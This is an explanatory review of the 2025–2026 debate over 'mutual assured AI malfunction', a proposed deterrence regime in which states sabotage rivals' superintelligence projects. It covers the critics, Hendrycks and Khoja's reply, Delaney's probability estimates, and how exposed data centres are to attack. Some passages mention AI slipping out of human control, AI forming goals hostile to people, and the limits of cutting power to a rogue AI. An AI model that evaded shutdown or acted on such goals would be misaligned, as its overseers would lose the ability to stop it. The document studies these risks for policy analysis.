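# Hendrycks and Coauthors' Replies to Critics of Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

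## What was proposed, who objected, and who replied?

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is a proposed form of deterrence between states in which any country that tries to gain sole control of superintelligence can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. Superintelligence (often ASI, for artificial superintelligence) means AI that far exceeds human ability at nearly all cognitive tasks. *Superintelligence Strategy*, a paper on AI and national security, proposed MAIM in March 2025. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the data company Scale AI. Researchers in AI policy and international security soon objected that the scheme would not work as intended. Hendrycks replied that September in an essay with Adam Khoja, a researcher at the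 Center.

The name alludes to mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side strikes first because the victim could still retaliate with devastating force. The extent of the similarity became one of the main points in dispute.

### The proposal

The Center for AI Safety, in *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, summarised the argument as a dilemma. A state that builds superintelligence and keeps control of it can undermine its rivals' security. If the state loses control, every state is in danger, including the one that built the system. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect, and the authors predict that they will threaten or carry out sabotage.

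The first half of the dilemma depends on the possibility of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead so large that no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could resist the state that holds it. Hendrycks gave examples in a March 2025 podcast interview, *Dan Hendrycks on National Security in the Age of Superintelligent AI* (Frazier, Hendrycks and Patja, 2025). AI might make the oceans transparent enough to reveal nuclear submarines, or help design a missile defence that blunts a retaliatory strike. Either would weaken the threat that MAD rests on. But Hendrycks did not expect every dangerous capability to provoke sabotage between great powers. AI with expert virology skills would mostly help rogue actors, so the great powers would share an interest in keeping it out of circulation.

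The authors think the most likely route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, their term for fully autonomous AI research in which AIs design their successors. Hendrycks estimated roughly in the interview that a company with about 200 researchers might suddenly have 100,000 artificial ones of world-class ability, working around the clock at 100 times human speed. A country that was a few months ahead when the recursion began could end up very far ahead. It could also lose control of the process, a danger that Hendrycks said the three most-cited researchers in the field (Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Ilya Sutskever) all take seriously.

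In the paper, a maiming attack is any act that disables or delays a rival's AI project, from covert interference to a military strike. Such acts form an escalation ladder of increasingly severe steps, which runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and physical attacks on AI facilities to wider hostilities that threaten things unconnected with AI. David Abecassis, one of the critics, explained the ladder's purpose in *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. He wrote that a ladder gives the target a chance to back down before the next step. He added that it suits an attacker who can only find out whether a mild measure is enough by trying it.

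Abecassis also classified the ladder using an older distinction between deterrence by denial and deterrence by punishment. Denial discourages an act by making it likely to fail, as when a state arms an ally so that an invasion looks hopeless. Punishment threatens to harm whoever commits the act, even if the act succeeds; economic sanctions are the usual example. Most of the ladder works by denial, since sabotage takes away the project itself, but the top rungs, where the damage spreads beyond AI, are punishment.

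Deterrence also requires states to have some understanding of what will trigger a response. A red line is a threshold of rival activity that a state says, or hints, it will answer with sabotage. Hendrycks's example is a fleet of thousands of AIs doing fully automated AI research. States sometimes prefer strategic ambiguity, deliberately leaving unclear exactly what would trigger a response. The United States, for example, currently leaves open whether it would fight if China invaded Taiwan, so China cannot count on it to stay out.

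Hendrycks and his coauthors argue that governments would need to work to keep such a standoff stable. They want governments to settle the rungs of the escalation ladder in advance and to keep discussing where the red lines are. They also want data centres built far from cities, so that an attack on an AI project does not harm people living nearby. In the interview, Hendrycks compared this to "city avoidance", the Cold War idea of aiming nuclear weapons at military bases instead of cities. Finally, they want verification, through inspections and technical measures that let states check whether a rival is keeping to agreed limits. Hendrycks cites the Open Skies Treaty as a precedent, since its members accepted inspection of one another for the sake of stability.

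Hendrycks and his coauthors also ask states to be sparing with hardening, which means making an AI project harder to sabotage, for example by burying it, dispersing it or securing it better. MAIM's stability depends on each side leaving itself somewhat exposed, even though governments normally want their most valuable projects to be as safe as possible. Rivals fear a project that nobody can see into or stop, and a state that starts to build one gives them a reason to act while they still can.

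*Superintelligence Strategy* combines deterrence with nonproliferation (keeping dangerous AI capabilities, chips and model files away from terrorists) and competitiveness (using AI to strengthen the economy and the armed forces). The last two drew much less criticism. Hendrycks presented deterrence as an alternative to an American "Manhattan Project" for AI, in which the United States would build superintelligence first and then dictate terms to everyone else. Hendrycks told Frazier that by early 2025 China was too close behind for that plan to be dependable. The plan couldn't be carried out in secret either, because satellites would spot a trillion-dollar data centre in the desert and people would notice if several hundred leading researchers vanished.

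### The exchange, March to December 2025

The first substantial response came within weeks of the paper from the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) doubted that even a credible threat of sabotage would deter a state, because a state that halts its own project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged.

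On 2 April, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, argued in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* that AI development lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence effective. They listed seven such features, including clear red lines, visible attacks and near-certain retaliation, and judged four of them absent from MAIM and the other three doubtful.

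Two comments under their post defend the paper. The first is nearly identical to a post on X that Abecassis quotes and attributes to Hendrycks, so Hendrycks may well have written the comment too, though the similar wording doesn't prove it. The second concedes more. Its writer agrees that poor visibility and uncertainty about whether sabotage would work make MAIM less stable than MAD, but thinks neither is a pressing problem while security is terrible and there are few frontier data centres.

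Abecassis's essay followed on 11 April, with a note that it represents the author's views and not those of MIRI as a whole. Abecassis assesses the proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence, and mainly objects that MAIM lacks a clear red line that outsiders can monitor and that leaves enough time to react. In August, Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist at Virginia Commonwealth University, focused on monitoring. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, Arnold (2025) warned that states cannot see each other's progress well enough, and so will miss real threats and attack imaginary ones.

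These last three critiques all accept parts of the paper. Wildeford and Delaney endorse many of its recommendations, especially on nonproliferation and competitiveness. MIRI's essay agrees with its account of the strategic problem, that states will not sit idle while a rival builds superintelligence without restriction. Arnold thinks MAIM could work if someone fixed the monitoring. The critics mostly dispute whether mutual sabotage can be made stable, and much less whether states will be tempted by it.

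The reply appeared on 22 September 2025: Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, answered all four critiques by name. On 9 December Delaney came back to the subject alone. Delaney (2025), in *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, reviewed the arguments on both sides, with comments from Khoja and Abecassis among others. The review casts the United States as the leader in AI and China as the saboteur, purely to keep things simple, and breaks the case for MAIM into a chain of claims with a rough probability for each:

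- China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence (about 70%).
- If so, China will sabotage American projects badly enough to delay them by at least six months (about 60%).
- If both of those hold, the United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60%).

Multiplying the three probabilities gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that this dynamic slows AI development by six months or more. But the second claim already includes the six-month delay, so on these figures the chance of that delay is 0.7 × 0.6, or 42%. The 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also gives way. Either number is notable because Delaney had co-written a piece saying that mutual sabotage probably won't work.

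The review also clears up whether the paper is a forecast or advice, which had been unclear throughout the exchange. Wildeford and Delaney had complained in April that they could not tell. In the podcast, Hendrycks had leaned towards forecast, describing where the world might be once more decision-makers took AI seriously and adding that China was probably not thinking this way yet. The second commenter admitted that the paper could have been clearer and distinguished the two. The forecast is that states can cripple each other's large AI projects and have good reason to, and the advice is that they should preserve this mutual vulnerability even as the technology changes. Delaney concluded that the paper defends both. The difference matters for judging the replies, because evidence that states will sabotage each other's projects supports the forecast without showing that anyone should welcome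 it.

Two of the RAND authors have since proposed alternatives. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose making the American AI industry more resilient, which is in tension with MAIM's advice against hardening. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr favors mutual restraint and assurance, along with resilience, over threats of preventive war.

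### Who speaks for the proposal

Hendrycks wrote the September essay with Khoja, who studied mathematics and computer science at Berkeley and does technical and policy research at the Center for AI Safety. Hendrycks's co-authors on *Superintelligence Strategy*, Wang and former Google head Schmidt, did not sign the essay. Its concessions and changes of emphasis are therefore Hendrycks and Khoja's, and don't show that Schmidt or Wang agrees. In a note on a cross-post of the essay, Khoja suggested that it perhaps makes a better case for AI deterrence than the paper did.

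The main defence of MAIM appeared in *AI Frontiers*, an online magazine of commentary on AI. Hendrycks, one of the essay's two authors, is the magazine's editor-in-chief. The Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks founded and directs, employs both authors and funds the magazine. A note at the end of the essay discloses Hendrycks's editorship and the Center's funding. The magazine had also published Arnold's critique five weeks earlier, and it invites disagreement at the foot of its articles. The connection is no reason to dismiss the essay's arguments, but the essay is not an outside assessment. Hendrycks still writes for the magazine on other subjects, and *Suicidal Compassion* (Hendrycks, 2026) attacked the influence of utilitarian ethics at AI companies.

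Hendrycks and Khoja organized their reply into three parts, by theme rather than by critic. First, they argue that the pursuit of superintelligence creates the conflict with or without MAIM, so many complaints about their proposal are really complaints about the race. Second, they defend the proposal as a way to make that situation less volatile, useful even against a state that continues regardless. Third, they argue that an intelligence recursion is a workable red line and that deterrence can function without precise thresholds set in advance.

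## Would states really act against a rival's superintelligence project?

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call MAIM the default in *Superintelligence Strategy*, meaning that the leading AI powers are already in this position, whether or not anyone adopts it as a policy. This is true only if states can cripple a rival's project and want to badly enough to accept the risks. Their ability to do so depends on how exposed data centres and laboratories are. Critics had several doubts about their willingness, which depends on what governments fear and believe.

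### Why a rival might attack

The paper distinguishes two levels of military advantage. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could overpower its enemies in most conflicts, perhaps with a cyberweapon that wrecks their infrastructure, but their nuclear weapons would still deter it from going too far. A state with a "strategic monopoly" could disregard even those weapons. AI that finds every mobile missile launcher would help a state gain such a monopoly, as would the transparent oceans and missile defences Hendrycks described on the podcast. Only a strategic monopoly threatens a nuclear power's survival, so the argument for risking a war has to depend mostly on the prospect of one.

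The argument doesn't depend on any of these weapons working, because Hendrycks and his coauthors see superintelligence as a way to speed up all military research. For example, in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) suppose that by 2030 AI makes research on detecting submarines go ten times faster. Ten years of work would then yield a century of progress at the old rate. Before the last of the US Navy's twelve planned Columbia-class missile submarines was first deployed, the science would be 50 years beyond what planners expected at the end of that submarine's service life.

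The leading state could promise to use its system only for peaceful purposes, but Hendrycks and Khoja reply that an American promise would not reassure Russia, for one. Delaney considers how the United States might make such a promise binding. The rules that govern its AI's behaviour could forbid the system to help overthrow foreign governments and require it to block any attempt to build a successor without that rule. But Washington may not want to bind itself so strictly, and Delaney finds it hard to imagine any pledge that would still hold once the United States had a decisive advantage and outside pressure no longer worked. The United States might leave China alone anyway, since it would lose trade and perhaps a few cities in a confrontation, but China would have to rely on Washington's seeing it that way for its survival.

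The third step is the intelligence recursion. The paper's example starts with a single AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. Its developer makes 10,000 copies, which together do the work of a million researchers. The example then assumes only a tenfold overall speedup, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year.

Suppose one country starts a recursion three months before its rival and progresses at ten times the usual pace. By the time the rival begins, the first country has made progress that would usually take 30 months, so a three-month head start has put its AI two and a half years ahead.

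Nobody knows whether a recursion would go like this, but Hendrycks and Khoja point out that most of the leading AI companies are planning for one. They quote Sam Altman of OpenAI on doing a decade's research in a year or a month, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on turning a temporary lead into a durable one. Company heads have commercial reasons to talk this way, but the argument only requires a rival government to take the possibility seriously. Hendrycks and Khoja say that no state can base its security on the hope that the companies are wrong.

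Finally, the builder might lose control. Hendrycks and colleagues think this is likely if anyone starts a full-speed recursion with today's safeguards. They also expect governments to accept a risk of it above 10% rather than fall behind, so rivals cannot count on the leader to be careful. This fear doesn't depend on who is ahead or by how much, and it gives even countries that trust the United States a motive to act. Hendrycks and Khoja expect America's allies to be gravely concerned too.

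### How far ahead could one country get?

Wildeford and Delaney doubted that any country would get far enough ahead to dominate the rest. They observed that from 2022 to 2025 AI advanced at a manageable pace and the United States kept its lead, with China only about six months behind. They argued that if China fell further behind, it could probably steal the leading model, and that nuclear powers could probably protect their arsenals well enough to retaliate, whatever AI their enemies had.

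The second commenter under their post replied that the gap between countries' AI capabilities matters, not the absolute level. The commenter agreed that both sides would have less reason to sabotage each other if they were confident the gap would stay small throughout. But a recursion destroys that confidence because a small gap in time can become a large gap in capability. Hendrycks and Khoja gave the same answer in September.

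This is a good reply if progress can be that abrupt. Pruet and colleagues also find that the motive to attack depends on how abrupt progress is. They imagine two countries, one permanently behind in AI. If AI improves gradually, the trailing country loses by attacking and can tolerate the result of waiting. If AI improves in a sudden jump that brings decisive advantage, waiting may leave that country worse off than a war would. So the steady progress that Wildeford and Delaney described is evidence against a motive to attack for now, but it is weak evidence about what happens once AI research is fully automated.

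The commenter suggested that stealing a model is arguably itself a maiming attack, since it narrows the gap. The paper's example of an escalation ladder includes stolen model weights (the files that make up a trained model). But theft doesn't slow anyone down. If China could keep stealing American models, it would have little need for harsher measures, and both countries would end up with superintelligence instead of the stalemate the paper predicts. Theft would also make loss of control more likely, since two governments would be running the dangerous system. Delaney notes, though, that China might fall behind even with the same models because it has fewer chips.

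Hendrycks and Khoja do least to answer the point about nuclear forces. They write that a state with sole control of superintelligence "might even undermine nuclear deterrence altogether", but they don't discuss what other states could do to prevent it. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) cite the political scientist James Fearon, who argues that attempts to undermine deterrence could be defeated by countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. Delaney adds that a state can cut its nuclear command systems off from outside networks. A very good but imperfect attempt to disarm it could still leave dozens of warheads ready to launch.

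States could still have a motive to act despite this objection, because a government that wrongly thinks its deterrent is about to fail has the same reason to act as one that is right. Rendall and colleagues warn that even an unjustified fear of a disarming strike could make states quick to attack in a crisis.

The gap between American and Chinese AI models narrowed in 2026. In July, Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, reported that China's advances had put more pressure on American companies and left American AI policy at a crossroads. In September, ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026) also described China as closing the gap. The best Chinese models are still some months behind the strongest American ones, and the leading American laboratories have better models that they have not released. Chinese developers are also pursuing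 kinds of progress other than frontier capability, which Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes to constraints on the industry and Beijing's policy priorities.

A gap of months makes sabotage less tempting today, as Wildeford and Delaney argued. It also means that nearly all of the fear of domination comes from the recursion, and that each side can fear the other. In June, Quaggin (2026) reported in *US officials fear ‘supervillain’ China pulling ahead in AI race* that Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and Senator Jim Banks were worried about China eroding America's lead.

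### Would leaders see the danger and act on it?

The paper says that a standoff needs no lengthy treaty negotiations, only that states "collectively recognize their strategic situation". In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz thought this was a lot to require. Every major power would have to be confident that at least one other took superintelligence seriously. It would also have to believe that a rival would escalate to stop its development, and that the escalation would either succeed or end in total war. He found it strange to call a situation the default when it depends on so many shared beliefs.

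Wildeford and Delaney similarly thought that superintelligence might not be a winner-takes-all weapon and that, even if it was, governments might not recognise this with the high confidence that a hostile act requires. Hendrycks and Khoja say Abecassis shares the worry that states will lack foresight, but MIRI's essay supports that only indirectly. Abecassis argues there that leaders will find it very hard to weigh costs and benefits when so much about AI is uncertain, and that this could make them either cautious or reckless. Abecassis also asks why states had not yet visibly threatened or sabotaged each other's AI projects, beyond export controls, and leaves the question for later research.

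Hendrycks and Khoja reply that intelligence agencies and cyber commands routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare to disrupt it, even when little is at stake. They add that many analysts in the American national security establishment already know the arguments about superintelligence, so we should assume that Chinese analysts do too.

The first reply is convincing about preparation. A government could have good intelligence and working cyberweapons well before its leader has any opinion on superintelligence. But the political leadership would still have to order an attack that might start a war. The second reply is about analysts, and Hendrycks and Khoja offer no evidence for what it says about China.

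History offers some evidence for both sides. Mowshowitz observed that states have rarely attacked to stop a rival from arming, even when an attack would have made strategic sense and the danger was less speculative than superintelligence. North Korea, for example, bet correctly that nobody would escalate enough to stop it from getting nuclear weapons. Two of the paper's precedents fit this pattern. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but neither attack took place.

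*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that states have often sabotaged rivals' military technology, and says that a regime based on threats of sabotage "may be a default". Hendrycks and colleagues cite Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear facilities. These cases make the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, such as covert sabotage, believable. They are weaker evidence that China or the United States would bomb the other's data centres, because Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

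Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war to stop a nuclear-armed rival from doing something that looks harmless. They also expect policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical, which would at least make preventive war less likely. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and think a state might do so again if a rival's AI were clearly going through an intelligence explosion.

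Hendrycks and Khoja expect governments to accept sabotage more readily as they grasp what is at stake, and remark that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd to many people in 1930. But nuclear deterrence took shape after Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown everyone what the bomb could do. If a recursion moves as fast as the paper warns it might, governments may get no such demonstration while there is still time to act.

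### What officials have said in 2026

Analysts in Washington seem to take the arguments more seriously than the people they advise. Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior national security figures for their February paper, and one described the problem as a "visceral belief gap" rather than a lack of information. Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. None of the interviewees was confident that they could predict the future or knew the best course. The interviews support Hendrycks and Khoja's claim that the arguments have reached the security establishment, but also Wildeford and Delaney's doubt that governments will believe them strongly enough to act.

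Think tanks are studying the subject. *Superpowers and AGI*, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), describes how the United States or China might gain or lose power through AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks). President Trump's statements are mixed. Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" By November he was also saying that superintelligence "may be too super", a phrase jacquesthibs (2026) used in the title of *Trump on superintelligence*, a survey of the Chinese debate.

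Chinese officials have mostly talked about other dangers. In September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, warned that AI could pose an immediate risk to the Communist Party's hold on power, according to The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact* (2026). Chen runs the country's top intelligence agency, the kind of service that Hendrycks and Khoja expect to be alert, but his warning was about political stability at home. A Straits Times column that month, *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), said that Beijing had dismissed American talk of AI destroying humanity as fearmongering and worried more about people using AI to tear society apart.

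Loss of control has had more official attention. In January the *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper, published *为何全球关注超级人工智能* ("Why the world is watching superintelligence") by 彭 and 曾 (2026), a discussion between one of its commentators and the AI researcher Zeng Yi. In July Xi Jinping told an AI conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control and that safeguards against losing control must keep up with the technology. He also urged countries not to put their own security above that of others, as 袁 (2026) reported in *人工智能向何处去？* ("Where is AI heading?").

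In November the Party's theory journal, *Qiushi*, went further, warning that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with what people expect and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs reports that the China specialist Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The article may reflect only the journal's view, though, and it didn't call for slowing down. Days later, after meeting Xi in Shenzhen, Trump said the two had agreed on "joint guardrails" for AI.

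These public statements fit one half of the paper's dilemma much better than the other, though they are a poor guide to what a security service tells its leaders in private. Chinese officials have said that people could lose control of AI, but they have not said that an American superintelligence would end China's independence. A shared fear of losing control may also lead governments to negotiate before they try sabotage, as the November meeting suggests. But the two countries distrust each other, and the analysts in CBS News' *U.S. and China must get over mutual distrust on AI development* warned that the race could take humanity "off a cliff".

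A government that doubts superintelligence is coming also has little reason to attack an American project to build it, and it's unclear how many people in China expect it. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese AI companies take AGI seriously but not yet superintelligence, although the developer Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training". Rendall and colleagues see little public sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence.

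### Delaney's estimate

Delaney's three figures (70%, 60% and 60%, or about 25% together) are one researcher's judgement, and much depends on what each step means.

In the first step, China counts as losing nearly all its power if the Communist Party falls or the country stops being a great power. The 70% estimate is about what China would expect if America had superintelligence and nobody else came close, so the narrow gap of 2026 doesn't lower it. The gap affects the second step, because China has no reason to attack if it is confident that it can catch up or steal what it needs. Delaney expects Chinese awareness to grow as AI does more in the world, but thinks the establishment may still find talk of decisive advantage too futuristic.

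The second step counts China as acting only if its attacks cause a delay of at least six months, which leaves out espionage and nuisance attacks that cause only a few weeks of delay. A determined campaign that caused four months of delay would also count as not acting, so the step combines intent with success. Delaney thinks the strategic case for attacking is strong but that leaders and institutions would find it hard to start, partly because they would fear retaliation. Fighting over Taiwan could change that by making attacks on American soil seem less outlandish.

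In the third step, the United States gives way because its public cares much more about avoiding a world war than about dominance. Delaney also thinks that if China were worried enough to attack, it would probably agree to limit its own AI in exchange for an American slowdown. But hawks in Washington might call any concession weakness, or the government might assume China was bluffing, since China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little.

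Delaney describes the steps as largely independent and multiplies their figures. The multiplication doesn't require independence, because the second and third figures are already conditional on the earlier steps having happened. The connection between the steps matters when someone changes one of the numbers. If Washington convincingly promised to retaliate, and the chance of it backing down fell from 60% to 30%, changing that figure alone would give a total of about 13%. But China would also be less willing to attack a country that seemed ready to fight, as Delaney points out. If the second figure fell to 40% as a result, the total would be about 8%.

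In the same exercise, if Beijing were certain to see the danger, the first figure would rise to 100% and the total to 36%. Most of the remaining doubt is about whether China would attack effectively and how Washington would respond, and Chinese officials' speeches can't settle either question.

The estimate may also be too low. It covers only China, while the paper argues that any one rival could disable a project, and Delaney thinks Russia may have more reason to try because it can't compete in AI. Delaney's definition of acting also leaves out cases where deterrence works completely. If the United States expected an attack and decided not to race, China would have nothing to attack, so there would be no six-month delay from sabotage and the second step would count as a failure.

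## Can large AI projects be disabled, and will that remain true?

The second step in Delaney's estimate requires that China be willing to attack and that it set American AI back by at least six months. Several critics doubt that sabotage can reliably cause such a delay. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that AI development is "currently vulnerable to state sabotage", and that protecting a project "in the near term" would badly hurt its chances in the race. Both phrases are about the present, but the threat has to work when somebody is close to building superintelligence, and conditions may have changed by then.

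### Where the weaknesses are

According to Hendrycks and Khoja, frontier development needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres so large and hot that they are hard to put underground. Security at most laboratories is lax enough for a well-resourced state to access their information. Powerful states could also block the supply of the best AI chips for months or years.

The claim about size is easy to check. The research group Epoch AI estimates the capacity of big sites from satellite images, building permits and company announcements. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) put Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site first in November, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computing hardware, more than the roughly 800 megawatts the city of San Diego uses on average. The next two sites had about 946 and 824 megawatts, and Microsoft is building one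 in Wisconsin that should reach 2,263 megawatts in 2028. Epoch reports that about 80% of its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. If a research group can estimate capacity this closely, largely from public material, intelligence agencies surely know where the giant sites are.

The largest sites hold only part of the world's AI chips, though. Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center* estimates that its database covers 26% of global AI computing capacity as of March 2026, or the equivalent of 5.2 million Nvidia H100 chips out of 20.2 million sold. Epoch looked for the largest sites first, so it has probably missed few bigger ones, and much of the remaining capacity is presumably at smaller sites. Delaney's description of computing power as very centralised fits the record-breaking sites better than the total.

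The evidence on chips and laboratory security is older. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on what a national effort to build superintelligence would involve, warned that most AI chips are made and packaged in Taiwan and that moving this work to the United States would take years. It also warned that a project using existing suppliers might end up with Chinese backdoors in its data centres. The report raised concerns about developers' security too, but the evidence on security is the most likely to be out of date, because a company can improve its security much faster than chip production can move to the United States.

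Sabotage might also do damage without stopping a project. Delaney points out that China could tamper with American training runs, or just claim that it had. The United States might then not trust its own models with military work, the work a decisive advantage would have to come from.

### The cost of going underground

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang estimate in their paper that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and would raise a project's total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the largest sites now go from empty land to operation in under two years. By the paper's estimate, a site that takes two years to build above ground would take six to ten years underground.

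The computing capacity of the largest AI site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, according to Epoch AI. If that continued, a project that opened even two years late would face competing sites about ten times as large as those it was designed to match.

The cost of building underground looks less prohibitive than it did when the paper came out. Quartz (2026) reported that Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft together made $413 billion in capital investments in 2025, 84% more than the year before, and were expected to invest $600 billion to $700 billion in 2026. A rich government could find several hundred billion dollars if it thought its survival was at stake. But construction would still take years, and the money spent on it would not be available for chips.

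Building underground also gives rivals plenty of warning. The second commenter under Wildeford and Delaney's post suggested that a state could threaten to maim any project that started building a large underground data centre. The project would then be unprotected during years of construction. This is a good reply to the idea that states will escape MAIM by moving their projects underground. It works less well against the idea that they will escape through better computer security or cheaper training, since neither requires underground construction.

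### How long would a project stay stopped?

Mowshowitz read the paper as saying that a well-resourced effort could delay a project by some months, and he wasn't confident of even that. He presumed that developers keep backups, and it wasn't clear to him what a few months would achieve. On LessWrong, the forum where Hendrycks announced the paper, one commenter wrote that cyberattacks can't reliably disable anything for more than days or weeks, and that there were dozens of major data centre campuses, run by several fairly independent companies. Another commenter asked why China would stick to cyberattacks if it thought it was about to lose everything.

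Abecassis made the case against sabotage in more detail. Developers watch a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could go back to an earlier copy. Even Stuxnet probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis also drew on two tabletop exercises, in which participants play the parts of governments and companies. The American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both sides carried on more slowly. He had not yet seen a game in which sabotage stopped AI development, though he admitted the sample was small. The results of these games also depend heavily on what the organisers assume about sabotage.

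Kahn (2026) reported in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* that Iranian drones or missiles hit three Amazon data centres in March 2026 and forced them offline, disrupting services including banking and payments. Cloud companies normally protect their customers by keeping spare capacity at other sites. Christian (2026) explained in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* that this failed because the strikes damaged several sites at once. At the end of April, Amazon still expected repairs in the Emirates to take several months, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026).

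Physical attacks can therefore disable a site for much longer than days or weeks, and perhaps for the six months in Delaney's definition. But these were ordinary cloud facilities. A frontier developer with campuses in several places could move its most important work, so losing a building for six months need not delay its AI by six months.

Cutting off the electricity looks less effective. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a Brown University white paper from October, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) asked whether American authorities could stop an out-of-control AI by shutting off its power. In two recent incidents, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection, and the paper calls grid disconnection "at best a weak backstop". Many of the obstacles it describes are legal and would not constrain a foreign saboteur, but backup generators would run no matter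 who cut the connection.

Some new campuses will barely use the grid. Axios' *Cracks appear in the vision of off-grid AI data centers* (2026) cited a count of 12 projects that would rely mainly on their own power, with a combined announced capacity of 10.6 gigawatts. Such projects have had early problems. At a small site in Virginia, the gas turbines were out of service for 24 hours in July, but the data centre kept running on diesel.

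*Can the U.S. and China Deny AI*, a LessWrong post, goes further than the others by estimating how long physical attacks would delay AI progress. It starts from forecasts of each country's computing power and of progress in algorithms, removes some of the computing power, and calculates how much later the country would reach a given level of AI. The estimated delay is very roughly one to five years, and never more than three if the attack comes in the last year before superintelligence.

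The delays are this short because the industry is growing so fast. Each year's new chips add more computing power than the previous year's, so losing 90% of a country's existing computing power has little lasting effect. The government could also take over the surviving chips and give nine-tenths of them to its leading developer, which nearly cancels the delay in some of the author's scenarios. After a weaker attack, the developer could end up with more computing power than it would have had in peacetime.

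These results assume that the attacked country wants to keep racing and will pay whatever it takes to rebuild on schedule. Private investors might well lose interest in data centres that a foreign power had started bombing, which would lengthen the delay. The author also models only the destruction of computing hardware, so we can learn little from the results about cyberattacks or other covert sabotage.

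The post does more to undermine the claim that deterrence would be mutual. It estimates that China has about 14% of the world's AI computing power and assumes that this share falls to 9% by the time of an attack. China would have far more to destroy than the United States would, and its armed forces are less able to operate so far from home, so the author thinks a Chinese first strike would be almost infeasible. If that is right, the country most likely to make a bid for superintelligence, the United States, is also the hardest for its main rival to stop by force. China would have to depend on the lower rungs of the escalation ladder, which the critics expect to cause the shortest delays.

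Hendrycks and Khoja want MAIM to hold off superintelligence "for some years", until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. A delay of one to five years would fit that aim if governments spent the time negotiating. Even six months would matter to a country only a few months behind, because it might catch up. The LessWrong critic doubts that a delay won by bombing would be much use, since the victim would probably move its research into hardened facilities under military supervision and trust the attacker even less.

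### Spreading out and getting cheaper

Wildeford and Delaney listed several ways for a project to survive. Its owners could rebuild a destroyed data centre, move training elsewhere, or spread it over many sites from the start. Researchers could also keep improving their algorithms, which doesn't require any particular building.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project would take too much time and effort. That is reasonable for dispersed training, which Mowshowitz also expects to be less efficient. A country with a narrow lead might lose it by spreading out, but one with a long lead could tolerate some inefficiency, and rivals would most want to stop the country with the long lead.

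The answer doesn't work for algorithms, because better algorithms make a project both more competitive and harder to stop. A commenter under Delaney's review estimated that algorithms currently improve about threefold a year. At that rate, the same result would take 243 times less computing after five years, so a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $4 million. A government could hide a project of that size fairly easily.

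A cheap run like this would only reproduce what the biggest sites had produced five years earlier. An intelligence recursion would also need many chips to run its artificial researchers, so large data centres would still be an advantage. But if a fixed level of AI is enough to start a recursion, the cost of reaching that level will keep falling, and eventually attacks on the largest sites will no longer keep a determined state from getting there. The commenter expects low-level sabotage to work for a few years, until either training becomes too cheap to police or defences become too good.

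Finished models are harder to stop than unfinished ones. Colgan and colleagues note that running a model takes far less computing power than training it, so the sites that could run one are smaller, more numerous and less visible than the sites that could train one. A saboteur who destroys the data centre after training ends may find that the model is already running elsewhere.

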